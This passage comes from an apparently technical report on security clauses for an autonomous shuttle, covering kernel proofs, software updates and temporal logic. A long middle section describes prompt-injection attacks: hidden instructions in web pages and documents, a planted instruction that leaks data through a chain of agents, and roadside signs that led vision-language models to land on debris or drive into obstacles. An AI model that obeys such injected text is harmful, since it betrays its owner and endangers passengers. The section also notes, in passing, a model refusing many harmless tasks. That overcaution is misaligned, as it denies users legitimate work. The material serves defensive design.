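The configuration matters just as much, because the kernel enforces whatever permissions the engineers give it. If they mistakenly give the display a capability for the brakes, the display can brake the shuttle even though the proof remains valid. The proofs also apply only to particular processors and versions of the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains them, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. In June it had proved the correctness of the version for real-time systems such as cars, but on RISC-V processors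 and not yet on Arm. Engineers who run the real-time kernel on a shuttle's Arm processor therefore can't simply cite "the seL4 proof".

Timing needs separate evidence, because a proof that the kernel gives the right result doesn't show how quickly it does so. The engineers have to measure or calculate whether the braking program finishes within its 2 milliseconds. Until June 2026 the proof about information flow required one fixed timetable for the system's whole life. Proofcraft has since extended it to systems that switch between several timetables, for instance one for starting up and one for driving.

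### Proofs for ordinary software

The seL4 team spent 11 person-years proving the kernel correct and nine more developing the tools and methods for the proof. Because proofs take this much work, a buyer could ask for a proof of the kernel and little else. The managers of HACMS advised against verifying existing code, because writing the code and its proof together was easier.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test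 programs would end normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. Testing could not establish this, because trying all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs of just 8 bytes would take about 585,000 years at a million tests a second.

People don't have to trust the model that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects any invalid step, so the model's mistakes only waste time.

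The limits of these proofs lead to requirements. A 500 MB map file exceeds the size limit, so the shuttle must refuse or split it before the library reads it. Each proof covers a library only as one test program uses it, but the shuttle's software may call it with other settings. The proofs also assume a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, so they don't apply to code compiled for the shuttle's Arm processor.

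Other projects have verified software on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) used AI agents to prove much stronger properties of the Signal messaging protocol's unmodified code on 64-bit Arm, including that each message comes from its named sender. Their proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but a sceptic needs to examine only the 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties.

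Somebody has to check the specifications themselves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications and assumptions. There is good evidence for this. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked a collection of 161 specifications used to test AI verification tools and found 80 that were arguably wrong, even though its creators had accepted each one. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million runs of a verified compression program, which revealed no memory errors in the program's own code. The two bugs that turned up were outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the runtime, the software that supports the program as it runs.

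A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. For example, a library that read every speed limit as 80 km/h could still be proven never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for.

The shuttle's engineers can now reasonably require a no-crash proof for every program that reads outside data, such as images, radio messages and map files. The CD player in the car Kohno and Savage studied had the kind of flaw that such a proof rules out. It also takes less work than it used to to prove that the shuttle brakes when it should, but people still have to define when it should brake.

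### Updates

Software without a full proof will need repairs, and AI has made flaws much easier to find. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects by May 2026, so many that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. The manufacturer therefore has to be able to update the shuttle's software quickly, but anyone who controls the update process can take control of every shuttle in the fleet.

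Uptane is an open standard for vehicle software updates, designed on the assumption that attackers will eventually steal a key. It splits the authority to approve software between two repositories. The image repository lists every approved file, and the manufacturer keeps the keys that sign this list offline. The director, an online server, selects the files each vehicle should install and lists them for that vehicle. An onboard computer that carries out Uptane's full check installs a file only if its descriptions in both lists match exactly.

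Each store also divides signing among four roles. The root role names the keys for the other roles. The targets role signs the list of files, the snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, and the timestamp role regularly signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest record.

In a rollback attack, an attacker sends a genuine old version of the software with a known flaw. Uptane prevents this much as a message counter prevents replays. Every list has a version number, and the vehicle refuses any list with a lower number than the last one it accepted. Each file should also have its own release number, so that an attacker who controls the director can't choose an old file. If an update is faulty, the manufacturer can still return to the old code by releasing it under a new number.

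| What the attacker steals | What they can do to a computer that makes the full check |
|---|---|
| A timestamp key | Hide new updates for a while, until other signed records expire |
| A snapshot key | Nothing, because the timestamp role has to confirm each record |
| The key that signs the image repository's list | Nothing, because the director has to choose the same file |
| All the director's online keys | Withhold updates, or choose genuine files that don't work together |
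| One root key | Nothing, if the rules require several root keys to sign together |

Uptane lets small computers make a partial check, which relies on the director's signature alone. An attacker who has the director's keys and controls the computer that distributes updates inside the vehicle can install forged software on any computer that makes only the partial check. The steering and braking computers therefore need the full check. Expiry dates work only if the clock is correct, so the engineers have to protect the clock here as well.

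Some attacks don't require a stolen key. If an attacker blocks the connection, the shuttle can stay in the depot after a week without confirmation that its software is current. An attacker can also insert code into an update before the manufacturer signs it, as happened in 2020 when the software company SolarWinds distributed a hostile update with its own valid signature. Separating components is the main protection in that case, because the hostile update has only the permissions of the component it replaces.

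### Suppliers

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. In 2024 an engineer discovered that somebody had hidden a backdoor in two versions of XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A manufacturer with complete lists could have found every affected vehicle within minutes. Before the discovery, the lists would not have revealed the backdoor, because they don't record whether a component contains malicious code.

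Suppliers often refuse to show their source code, but the buyer can still set requirements for how the part behaves at its connections. The supplier has to list every message the part sends or needs to receive, and the shuttle's gateway blocks the rest. The supplier also has to declare any radio inside the part, and a tester can check that declaration with a receiver. The contract can require a component list, a deadline for reporting and repairing flaws, and permission for the buyer's testers to attack the part.

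These demands work on a careless supplier, but a dishonest one can sign the contract and lie, so the buyer should also ask what the part could do if all its software were hostile. The HACMS helicopter withstood hostile software in its camera because its designers had limited what the camera could reach, so nobody had to inspect the camera's code. For a part that can't be contained this way, such as the lidar, the buyer should insist on seeing the code or a proof, or accept the residual risk.

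A supplier may stop supporting a part years before the vehicle is retired. If the shuttle runs for 15 years and the lidar's supplier fixes flaws for only eight, nobody will fix the lidar for the last seven. The buyer can ask the supplier to leave its source code with a third party, who releases it when support ends. Otherwise the operator has to replace the part, disconnect it from anything an attacker can reach, or retire the shuttle. The manufacturer may also close, and its signed update records would then expire with nobody able to renew them. The root keys should therefore pass to someone who can appoint new signers.

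### The shuttle's software clause

The clause should define a software attacker who can run any code with administrator rights in any one component outside a trusted list. The list contains the kernel, the gateway, the lidar, the update program, and the programs that compute the position, plan the path, steer and brake. The attacker also controls the connection that delivers updates and holds any one update key. Hostile code in a trusted component is a residual risk, so the engineers have good reason to keep the list short. The limits of one component and one key are illustrative.

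> The shuttle shall stay in its lane, keep to its route and brake for obstacles as the other clauses require, in all conditions in which it carries passengers and whatever code the software attacker runs. The passenger display may request the next stop and shall have no other effect on steering or braking. No computer shall start or install software that is forged, or older than the version it last accepted. The shuttle shall install updates only in the depot, and shall pass a braking test there before it carries passengers again. It shall leave the depot only if it has confirmed within the past 7 days that its software is current. If a flaw lets an attacker escape from a component, the manufacturer shall repair it within 14 days of learning of it, or the operator shall withdraw the shuttle. This applies to every supplier's parts for as long as the shuttle is in service. To show that the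 shuttle meets these requirements, the manufacturer shall provide machine-checked proofs for the kernel, on the processor and in the configuration that the shuttle uses. It shall also provide proofs that no program that reads outside data can crash or misuse memory on any input the shuttle lets through to it. Testers who know the design shall then attack a moving shuttle on a track for six weeks, with administrator rights in each untrusted component in turn, without causing a failure.

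## Instructions hidden in what a system reads or sees

An attacker can also influence a language model without running any code, by placing text where the model will read it. Researchers call this prompt injection. A language model processes its owner's instructions, the user's request and any outside text as one sequence of tokens. As Rijo explains in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026), nothing in the sequence marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. Developers train models to give priority to the owner's instructions, but training does not guarantee that they will. Text on a web page, in an email or on a road sign can therefore act as a command.

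Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a harmless case. He asked two AI assistants to answer an algebra quiz whose file contained an extra problem, invisible on the page but readable by software that extracted the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) hid six instructions in a fake council page about bin collections. Four reached the model as ordinary text, because the software that extracts text from a page ignores styling such as white letters on a white background. A person would have read that the service cost £52, while the hidden text instructed the model to say it was free.

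A more serious case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

### Why the attack is hard to specify

Suppose somebody beside the shuttle's route holds up a board that reads "Speed limit 80". The camera captures the board accurately and the language model reads it correctly, unlike a network that misreads a sign because of a sticker. Every part of the shuttle is working as its designers intended, and nobody has forged a message or altered a program.

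Of the six properties that a communication clause can require, an injected instruction lacks only authority. An email containing one may still carry a valid signature from a genuine sender.

The engineers need a clause that specifies how text may affect the shuttle's behavior. They can't make the shuttle ignore all text, because it has to react when a road crew puts up a "Road closed" sign, and they can't just ban certain words, because a prankster can put up the same sign. There are three main ways to write the clause.

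### Limiting how often attacks succeed

A clause could require that no more than 1% of the attacks in a named test set succeed. Compliance is easy to test, and developers already publish such figures. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which come from the user, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which come from outside content. For the shuttle, an injection in a passenger's request would be direct, and one on a sign would be indirect.

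A failure rate of 2.87% sounds low, but a sign can stay up all day. If the shuttle passes it 40 times and each pass is an independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9713⁴⁰ ≈ 69%

Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition still helps the attacker. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after eight, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than others. If a clause gave a percentage without specifying the setting and the number of attempts, the same model could pass or fail.

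Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by an outside company, Gray Swan. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a perfect score is weak evidence, though. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on agents using GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. They caution that this result may reflect the attacks in the test more than the model, since entrants in a large competition, who could adapt their attacks, found some that worked on every leading model tested. A success rate is a reasonable basis for choosing between two models, but it doesn't show what happens when an attack succeeds.

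### Keeping outside data from choosing actions

A stricter clause would forbid the system from letting outside data determine which action it takes, however the model responds to that data. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, comes close to meeting this requirement. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models, only one of which reads outside text.

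*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with an example like this one. An assistant's owner asks it to email Bob the time of a meeting, using the address in the team's messages.

1. **Planning.** The first model sees only the owner's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads the messages, finds Bob's address in them and sends him the time.
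2. **Reading.** The second model reads the messages and returns an address. If a message contains an order to forward the company's contracts to a stranger, nothing happens, because the second model has no tools and the first never sees the message.
3. **Tracking.** An interpreter, the software that runs the plan, tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values depends on their tags too.
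4. **Checking.** Before the interpreter uses a tool, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the action.

The last two steps are necessary because an attacker could post a false address for Bob. The plan would not change, but the message would go to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by blocking any address that came from the messages, but it would also block Bob's real address if that appeared only in the messages.

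Peters-Gill and colleagues define the property that the first two steps provide. The agent's plan may depend only on the owner's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Outside data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. If the shuttle's plan says "if the road is closed, take the diversion", a false sign can send it onto the diversion but can't add a new destination. A clause that barred outside data from affecting the choice of action would therefore rule out CaMeL and any shuttle that responds to road signs. A more realistic clause would let outside data affect only which of the actions the owner has already allowed for is taken.

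This protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, in which one read a database, one coordinated the work and one sent notifications. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of some job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its owner's instruction and sent the email.

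The proposed remedy gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. The shuttle would have the same weakness if its language model described signs in free text to a second model that planned the route.

### What separation costs

AgentDojo, the usual test for these designs, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, including banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports 963 attacks on CaMeL with each of two models. One attack succeeded with o4-mini and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the setting. With Gemini, it completed about half the tasks in three settings but only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

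When *SecureClaw* (2026) repeated the test with an adapted version of CaMeL, all 629 attacks failed, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. CaMeL also uses more computing than running with no defence. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a version of AgentDojo for several agents, without any policies. The table shows their results for three of the five models.

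| Model | Measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| | Ordinary tasks completed | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Attacks that succeeded | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Ordinary tasks completed | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Attacks that succeeded | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Ordinary tasks completed | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |

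Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, which lowered its completion figures. On the tasks it didn't refuse, completion fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. With GPT-5.5, a buyer would give up about 20 percentage points of completed tasks with no measured reduction in attacks. The benefit would be protection against attacks the test didn't include.

A fair objection to strict separation is that it removes much of what makes an agent useful. Somebody who asks an assistant to do whatever the plumber's email says wants outside text to choose the actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures occurred because the planning model had to finalize its plan before it saw the data and couldn't add a step later. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents that handled shopping, daily life and work on the code-sharing site GitHub, because its planner couldn't lay out the tasks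 in advance.

Plans also get much larger in open-ended work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to operate a computer through its screen. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and outside data may be able to steer many of those branches.

The policies can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), turning them on cut CaMeL's success to 18 of 48 banking tasks. Randori, the paper's own design, always enforces its rules but completed roughly twice as many. This suggests that part of the loss comes from how strict the particular policies are. One way to relax them is endorsement, in which the system accepts a specific piece of outside data as trustworthy, for example after the owner has confirmed Bob's address.

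Better models may further reduce the loss in task success, although the evidence is mixed. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 82.1%, but Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%.

The objection is strong for a general assistant, whose owner can't list its tasks in advance, but much weaker for the shuttle, which needs to respond to text in only a few ways.

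### Limiting what an agent may combine

Another kind of clause restricts the model's permissions without changing the model itself. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the owner's secrets and send them out.

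Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates externally.

Meta's example is an assistant that has all three properties because it reads incoming email, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies. The rule allows such an agent if a person approves its actions, so a designer could have it write drafts for the owner to send.

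An inspector can check such a clause from a list of permissions, without attacking the model. But limiting the clause to one session leaves a gap. An agent might read a hostile page today, save a note about it, and act on the note tomorrow when it has access to private data. The clause should count notes derived from untrusted text as untrusted input.

The rule also works poorly for vehicles. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any combination of two properties as safe, but a drone that reads signs and controls its own motors can crash even if it has no private data. If the engineer counts the motors as a sensitive system, the drone has all three properties, as does almost every vehicle that reads signs. The rule would then require a person to approve the movements of all these vehicles.

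### Commands placed in the scene

Researchers have shown that written signs can redirect robots and drones. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested systems that use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They assumed an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its software but can put a sign in view of its camera, knows the model's instructions, and can try out signs on the model beforehand.

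The researchers used a search program to choose each sign's wording and appearance. They tested the signs on images the program had not used, and also printed signs for a small robot car that faced an obstacle and should have stopped. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
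|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone searches for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car chooses a manoeuvre | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer anyway. In the car task, the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. The effect on GPT-4o was much larger. In one robot test, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the robot to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

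In a simulated landing, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When Burbano and colleagues put a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on the driving system, so people nearby might not understand the instructions on a sign.

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are old models, and newer ones may resist such signs better. The experiments are still useful for writing a clause because they show that the text doesn't have to be an order. The sign on the roof said it was safe to land, and in the search task a civilian car carried the name of a police force. Both statements were false, and a clause that only prohibited obeying commands from strangers would not cover them. The clause should limit what the vehicle does after reading any text.

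### The shuttle's instruction clause

The clause needs to define a text attacker, who can put any words, in any language, in view of the shuttle's cameras or into a passenger's request. This attacker knows the language model's instructions and can try as often as they like. The engineers should assume that the attacker can sometimes make the model produce any output. With this assumption, the engineers don't need to estimate a success rate, and the clause remains valid if the manufacturer replaces the model.

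The language model passes its output to the driving software as one of a few fixed messages, never as free text. All the figures are illustrative.

| Message from the language model | What the shuttle may do |
|---|---|
| A sign gives a speed limit | Slow down, but not below 5 km/h inside a junction |
| A sign says the road is closed | Take a diversion that the operator has approved |
| A passenger wants to get off | Call at the next stop |
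| A passenger asks it to wait | Delay its departure by up to 30 seconds, once per stop |
| The text is unclear | Send the picture to a person in the control centre |

For speed, the rule is

v = min(v_map, v_sign)

where v is the shuttle's speed limit, v_map is the limit on its stored map and v_sign is the limit that the model reports. The board that says 80 has no effect where the map says 30, and a genuine sign for roadworks can still slow the shuttle to 10. No wording can raise the limit, because v is never greater than v_map.

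Approved diversions count as part of the route, and each needs the same magnets and mapped signs as the main road. A false "Road closed" sign can still delay passengers, which the operator accepts as a residual risk. If the police want the shuttle to pass a red light, a remote operator has to drive it through at no more than 5 km/h.

The engineers also need to consider what the model tells passengers. After an emergency stop, an attacker could make it tell them to force the doors and leave, so safety announcements should use fixed wording. The clause reads:

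> The shuttle shall not exceed the speed limit on its map, pass a red light, ignore an obstacle, open its doors while moving or leave its route, whatever words the text attacker displays or puts into a passenger's request and whatever the language model outputs. Text may slow the shuttle, but not below 5 km/h inside a junction. Text may send it onto an approved diversion once per journey, and again only if a person in the control centre confirms that the road is closed. A passenger's request may only make it call at the next stop or delay its departure by up to 30 seconds, once per stop. The language model shall have no access to travel records or camera recordings, and shall not compose safety announcements. These requirements apply in all conditions in which the shuttle carries passengers. To show compliance, the manufacturer shall complete 300 track trials without a failure, using a test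 program that replaces the language model and sends the most harmful messages its connection allows. It shall complete another 300 with the real model, using signs and requests devised by testers who know the model's instructions, to find out whether any other program on board responds to words.

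## Stating security clauses in formal logic

The shuttle's clauses are written in English, and two engineers can read the same clause differently. Engineers can remove this ambiguity by rewriting the clause in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. A computer can then check whether clauses conflict and generate a monitor, a program that checks a running system for violations.

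Two of the shuttle's clauses can conflict. Suppose a remote operator is driving the shuttle through a junction when somebody jams the radio link and the satellite signal. The communication clause requires the shuttle to stop within 1.5 m, because it has stopped receiving commands. The clause on position sources requires it to stop outside any junction, because it has lost a position source. The shuttle can't do both if it is in the middle of a junction 15 m wide.

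*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes a method for checking by computer whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The engineers have to include the jamming as a formula, because otherwise the check will correctly show that both clauses can hold as long as nobody jams anything. They must then decide which clause takes priority. *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (2018) describes a method in which the user ranks the requirements, so that a system under attack gives up the less important ones first. Here, stopping at once should probably rank highest, since nobody is steering.

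### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, suits vehicles because it handles measured quantities and time in seconds. Its basic statements are comparisons such as e < 0.5, where e is the error in the shuttle's computed position, in metres. Engineers combine them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with three operators for time, which Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, define in this way:

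- **Always**, G≤t φ: the statement φ holds at every moment of the next t seconds.
- **Eventually**, F≤t φ: φ holds at some moment in the next t seconds.
- **Until**, φ U≤t ψ: ψ becomes true within t seconds, and φ holds up to that moment.

G without a time limit covers the whole run.

Take a simplified clause for the shuttle without road magnets: while the attacker stays within the bound, the position error stays under 0.5 m, or an alarm follows within 2.2 seconds and then a stop. Braking takes 2.8 seconds. Leaving the attacker bound aside for now, a direct translation is

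G(e < 0.5 ∨ F≤2.2(alarm ∧ F≤2.8 stopped))

This formula is wrong because it starts timing when the error reaches 0.5 m, when the shuttle is already at the edge of its lane. If the error keeps growing by 0.1 m per second, the shuttle may be 0.5 m over the line when it stops 5 seconds later. The engineers had calculated the 2.2 seconds from the start of the attack, but the English sentence allows both readings.

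The formula also allows a sudden error of 3 m, as long as an alarm and a stop follow. The engineers had ruled this out by limiting how fast the computed position can drift, and the sentence never mentioned that limit. A better version is

G(start → (G≤600(e < 0.5) ∨ (F≤2.2 alarm ∧ (e < 0.5) U≤5 stopped)))

After an attack starts, at least one of two conditions must hold. The first is that the error stays under 0.5 m for 600 seconds, which is how long the attacker can transmit. The second is that the alarm comes within 2.2 seconds, the shuttle stops within 5 seconds of the start of the attack, and the error stays under 0.5 m until the shuttle has stopped.

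### The margin of satisfaction

STL also measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. The margin of e < 0.5 is 0.5 − e. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives rules for combining margins: "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the smallest margin in its time window and "eventually" the largest. A positive result means the formula holds, and a negative result means it fails.

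The invented run below starts with an attack at 0 seconds, and the shuttle raises the alarm after 2.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error e (m) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Speed (m/s) | 8.3 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 − e (m) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.30 |

The first option in the formula fails because the error exceeds 0.5 m, which gives a margin of −0.30 or lower. In the second option, the alarm is on time, and the smallest value of 0.5 − e before the shuttle stops is 0.02. "Or" takes the larger margin, so the clause holds by 2 cm. The error of 0.80 m at 8 seconds doesn't matter because the shuttle is standing still.

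If the alarm had come at 2.2 seconds, the clause would still have held, but by only 3 mm. A pass-or-fail result would not show this margin, which a tester can use to tell which attacks are coming close to success.

STL can't express the roadside attacker's limit of ten minutes of transmission, because the attacker could transmit in short bursts and STL cannot add up the total time for which something is true. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* and extend STL with an operator that adds up the time.

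Software such as *RTAMT* (2025) computes margins while a robot is running. On a test track, instruments can supply the true position and testers know when each attack starts. In service, the shuttle has neither piece of information, so an onboard monitor has to check something it can measure, for example that the shuttle stops whenever two sources differ by more than 0.2 m. The monitor relies on the same sensor data that the attacker is trying to falsify, so it can report no violation while the shuttle is leaving its lane.

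### Every attacker within the bound

An STL formula describes one run, and a run contains only one attack. The clause has to hold for all attacks within the bound, so engineers can state it as a game between the controller and the attacker:

∃c ∀a: run(c, a) ⊨ φ

This means that there is a controller c such that, for every attacker strategy a within the bound, the resulting run satisfies φ. The order matters because if "for every a" came first, the engineers could choose a different controller for each attack, as though they knew in advance which one was coming. Niu and Clark (2019), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, likewise assume that the attacker sees the control policy before choosing an attack. This is realistic for a shuttle whose design the attacker knows.

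*Controller Synthesis for Linear Time-varying Systems with Adversaries* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) solves a version of the game in which the attacker adds a disturbance aₜ at each step t, and the sum of the squared disturbances can't exceed a budget b. Given b, the paper's program either finds control inputs that keep the system safe and bring it to its goal, or proves that none exist.

Their method separates the path the vehicle would follow without an attack from the furthest an attacker can push it off that path. Suppose an attacker can shift the shuttle sideways once a second for four seconds, with a budget of 0.01 for the sum of the squared shifts in metres. A single push can move it √0.01 = 0.1 m. Four pushes of 0.05 m use the same budget, since 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, but move it 0.2 m in total. The engineers can then reduce the shuttle's margin by 0.2 m on each side and solve an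 ordinary steering problem with no attacker in it.

Huang and colleagues found controllers in minutes for systems with up to 16 variables, such as an autonomous helicopter. Engineers can also use the method to find the largest budget a design can withstand, which helps in setting an attacker bound. But the method requires linear equations of motion, and a budget of this kind doesn't describe an attacker who can make one sensor report anything.

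Assuming the worst can also make a system too cautious. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis*, object that other agents usually have aims that don't entirely conflict with the system's. This is a good reason not to treat every cyclist as an adversary, but it doesn't apply to the roadside attacker, who may want any result, including harm to passengers.

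### Contracts and broken assumptions

Engineers can use assume-guarantee contracts to divide a large clause among components. Each contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. The shuttle's positioning software could assume that at least two of its three sources are accurate to 0.1 m, and guarantee that the position it computes is also accurate to 0.1 m. The steering software could assume an accurate position and guarantee that the shuttle stays in its lane. Each supplier can check its own component, and the engineers check that each guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption.

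The trap is in the "if". The flight control software built for fewer than 100 planes could stop serving them all once the 101st arrived, because logic treats "if A, then B" as "A is false, or B is true". Let b mean that the attacker is within the bound, and C be the clause above. The contract is

G b → C

Suppose an attacker is spoofing the satellite signal and a flash of light disturbs the lidar for a tenth of a second. Two sources are now false, so the assumption "always b" is false for the whole journey. The shuttle would satisfy the contract even if it drove into a river an hour later, which gives an attacker a strong reason to break the assumption. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes the same problem, in which a single violation of the assumption makes the formula true even if the guarantee also fails.

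Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, respond by replacing true and false with five grades. For the statement "always p", they are, from best to worst:

1. p holds at every moment.
2. p fails at only a finite number of moments.
3. p holds infinitely often and also fails infinitely often.
4. p holds at only a finite number of moments.
5. p never holds.

An "if … then" statement is now fully true only if the guarantee's grade is at least as good as the assumption's. If the attacker exceeds the bound a finite number of times, the shuttle may leave its lane but must eventually return to it for good. Engineers can write their formulas as before, without supplying extra numbers. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) combines these grades with the game form.

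Requiring graceful decline is right, but these grades are too coarse for a shuttle. They do not separate a brief swerve into the oncoming lane from an hour spent there, because software that checks its position ten times a second records a finite number of moments in both cases. The grades were meant for systems that run forever, whereas a shuttle's journeys end. Tabuada and Neider's logic also does not distinguish breaking one assumption from breaking several. The engineers therefore still need a second clause with a deadline, such as one requiring the shuttle to stop within 5 seconds of any sign that two sources are false.

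### Properties of pairs of runs

The software clause allows the passenger display to request the next stop but not to affect braking in any other way. Engineers cannot check this from a single run. If the shuttle brakes just after the display sends a strange message, either the message or a pedestrian may have caused it to brake. The engineers need to compare this run with another in which everything is the same except what the display does.

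In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference between two users to mean that one user's actions don't change what the other observes. In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperties" for all properties that relate several runs. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) formally defines an ordinary property as a set of allowed runs, so an inspector can judge each run separately. It defines a hyperproperty as a set of allowed systems, each represented by all its possible runs.

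HyperLTL, a logic for such properties, adds "for every run" and "for some run" to temporal logic. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives formulas for several versions of noninterference. Adapted to the shuttle, one of them becomes

∀π ∀π′: (brake_π = brake_π′) W (trusted_π ≠ trusted_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, "brake" is the braking command, and "trusted" stands for all the inputs that may affect it, including permitted stop requests. W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require the right-hand side ever to become true. The formula requires braking to be the same in both runs at least until their trusted inputs differ. So nothing the display sends, other than a permitted stop request, can make the shuttle brake or prevent it from braking.

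Exact equality is too strict for measured quantities. HyperSTL, the version for continuous signals, which *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) uses for planning, allows comparisons such as

|brake_π − brake_π′| < 0.1

with braking in metres per second squared. A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a computer usually can't check them all. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) therefore uses a version with probabilities, which engineers can test on a sample of runs. Sampling suits random faults better than attackers.

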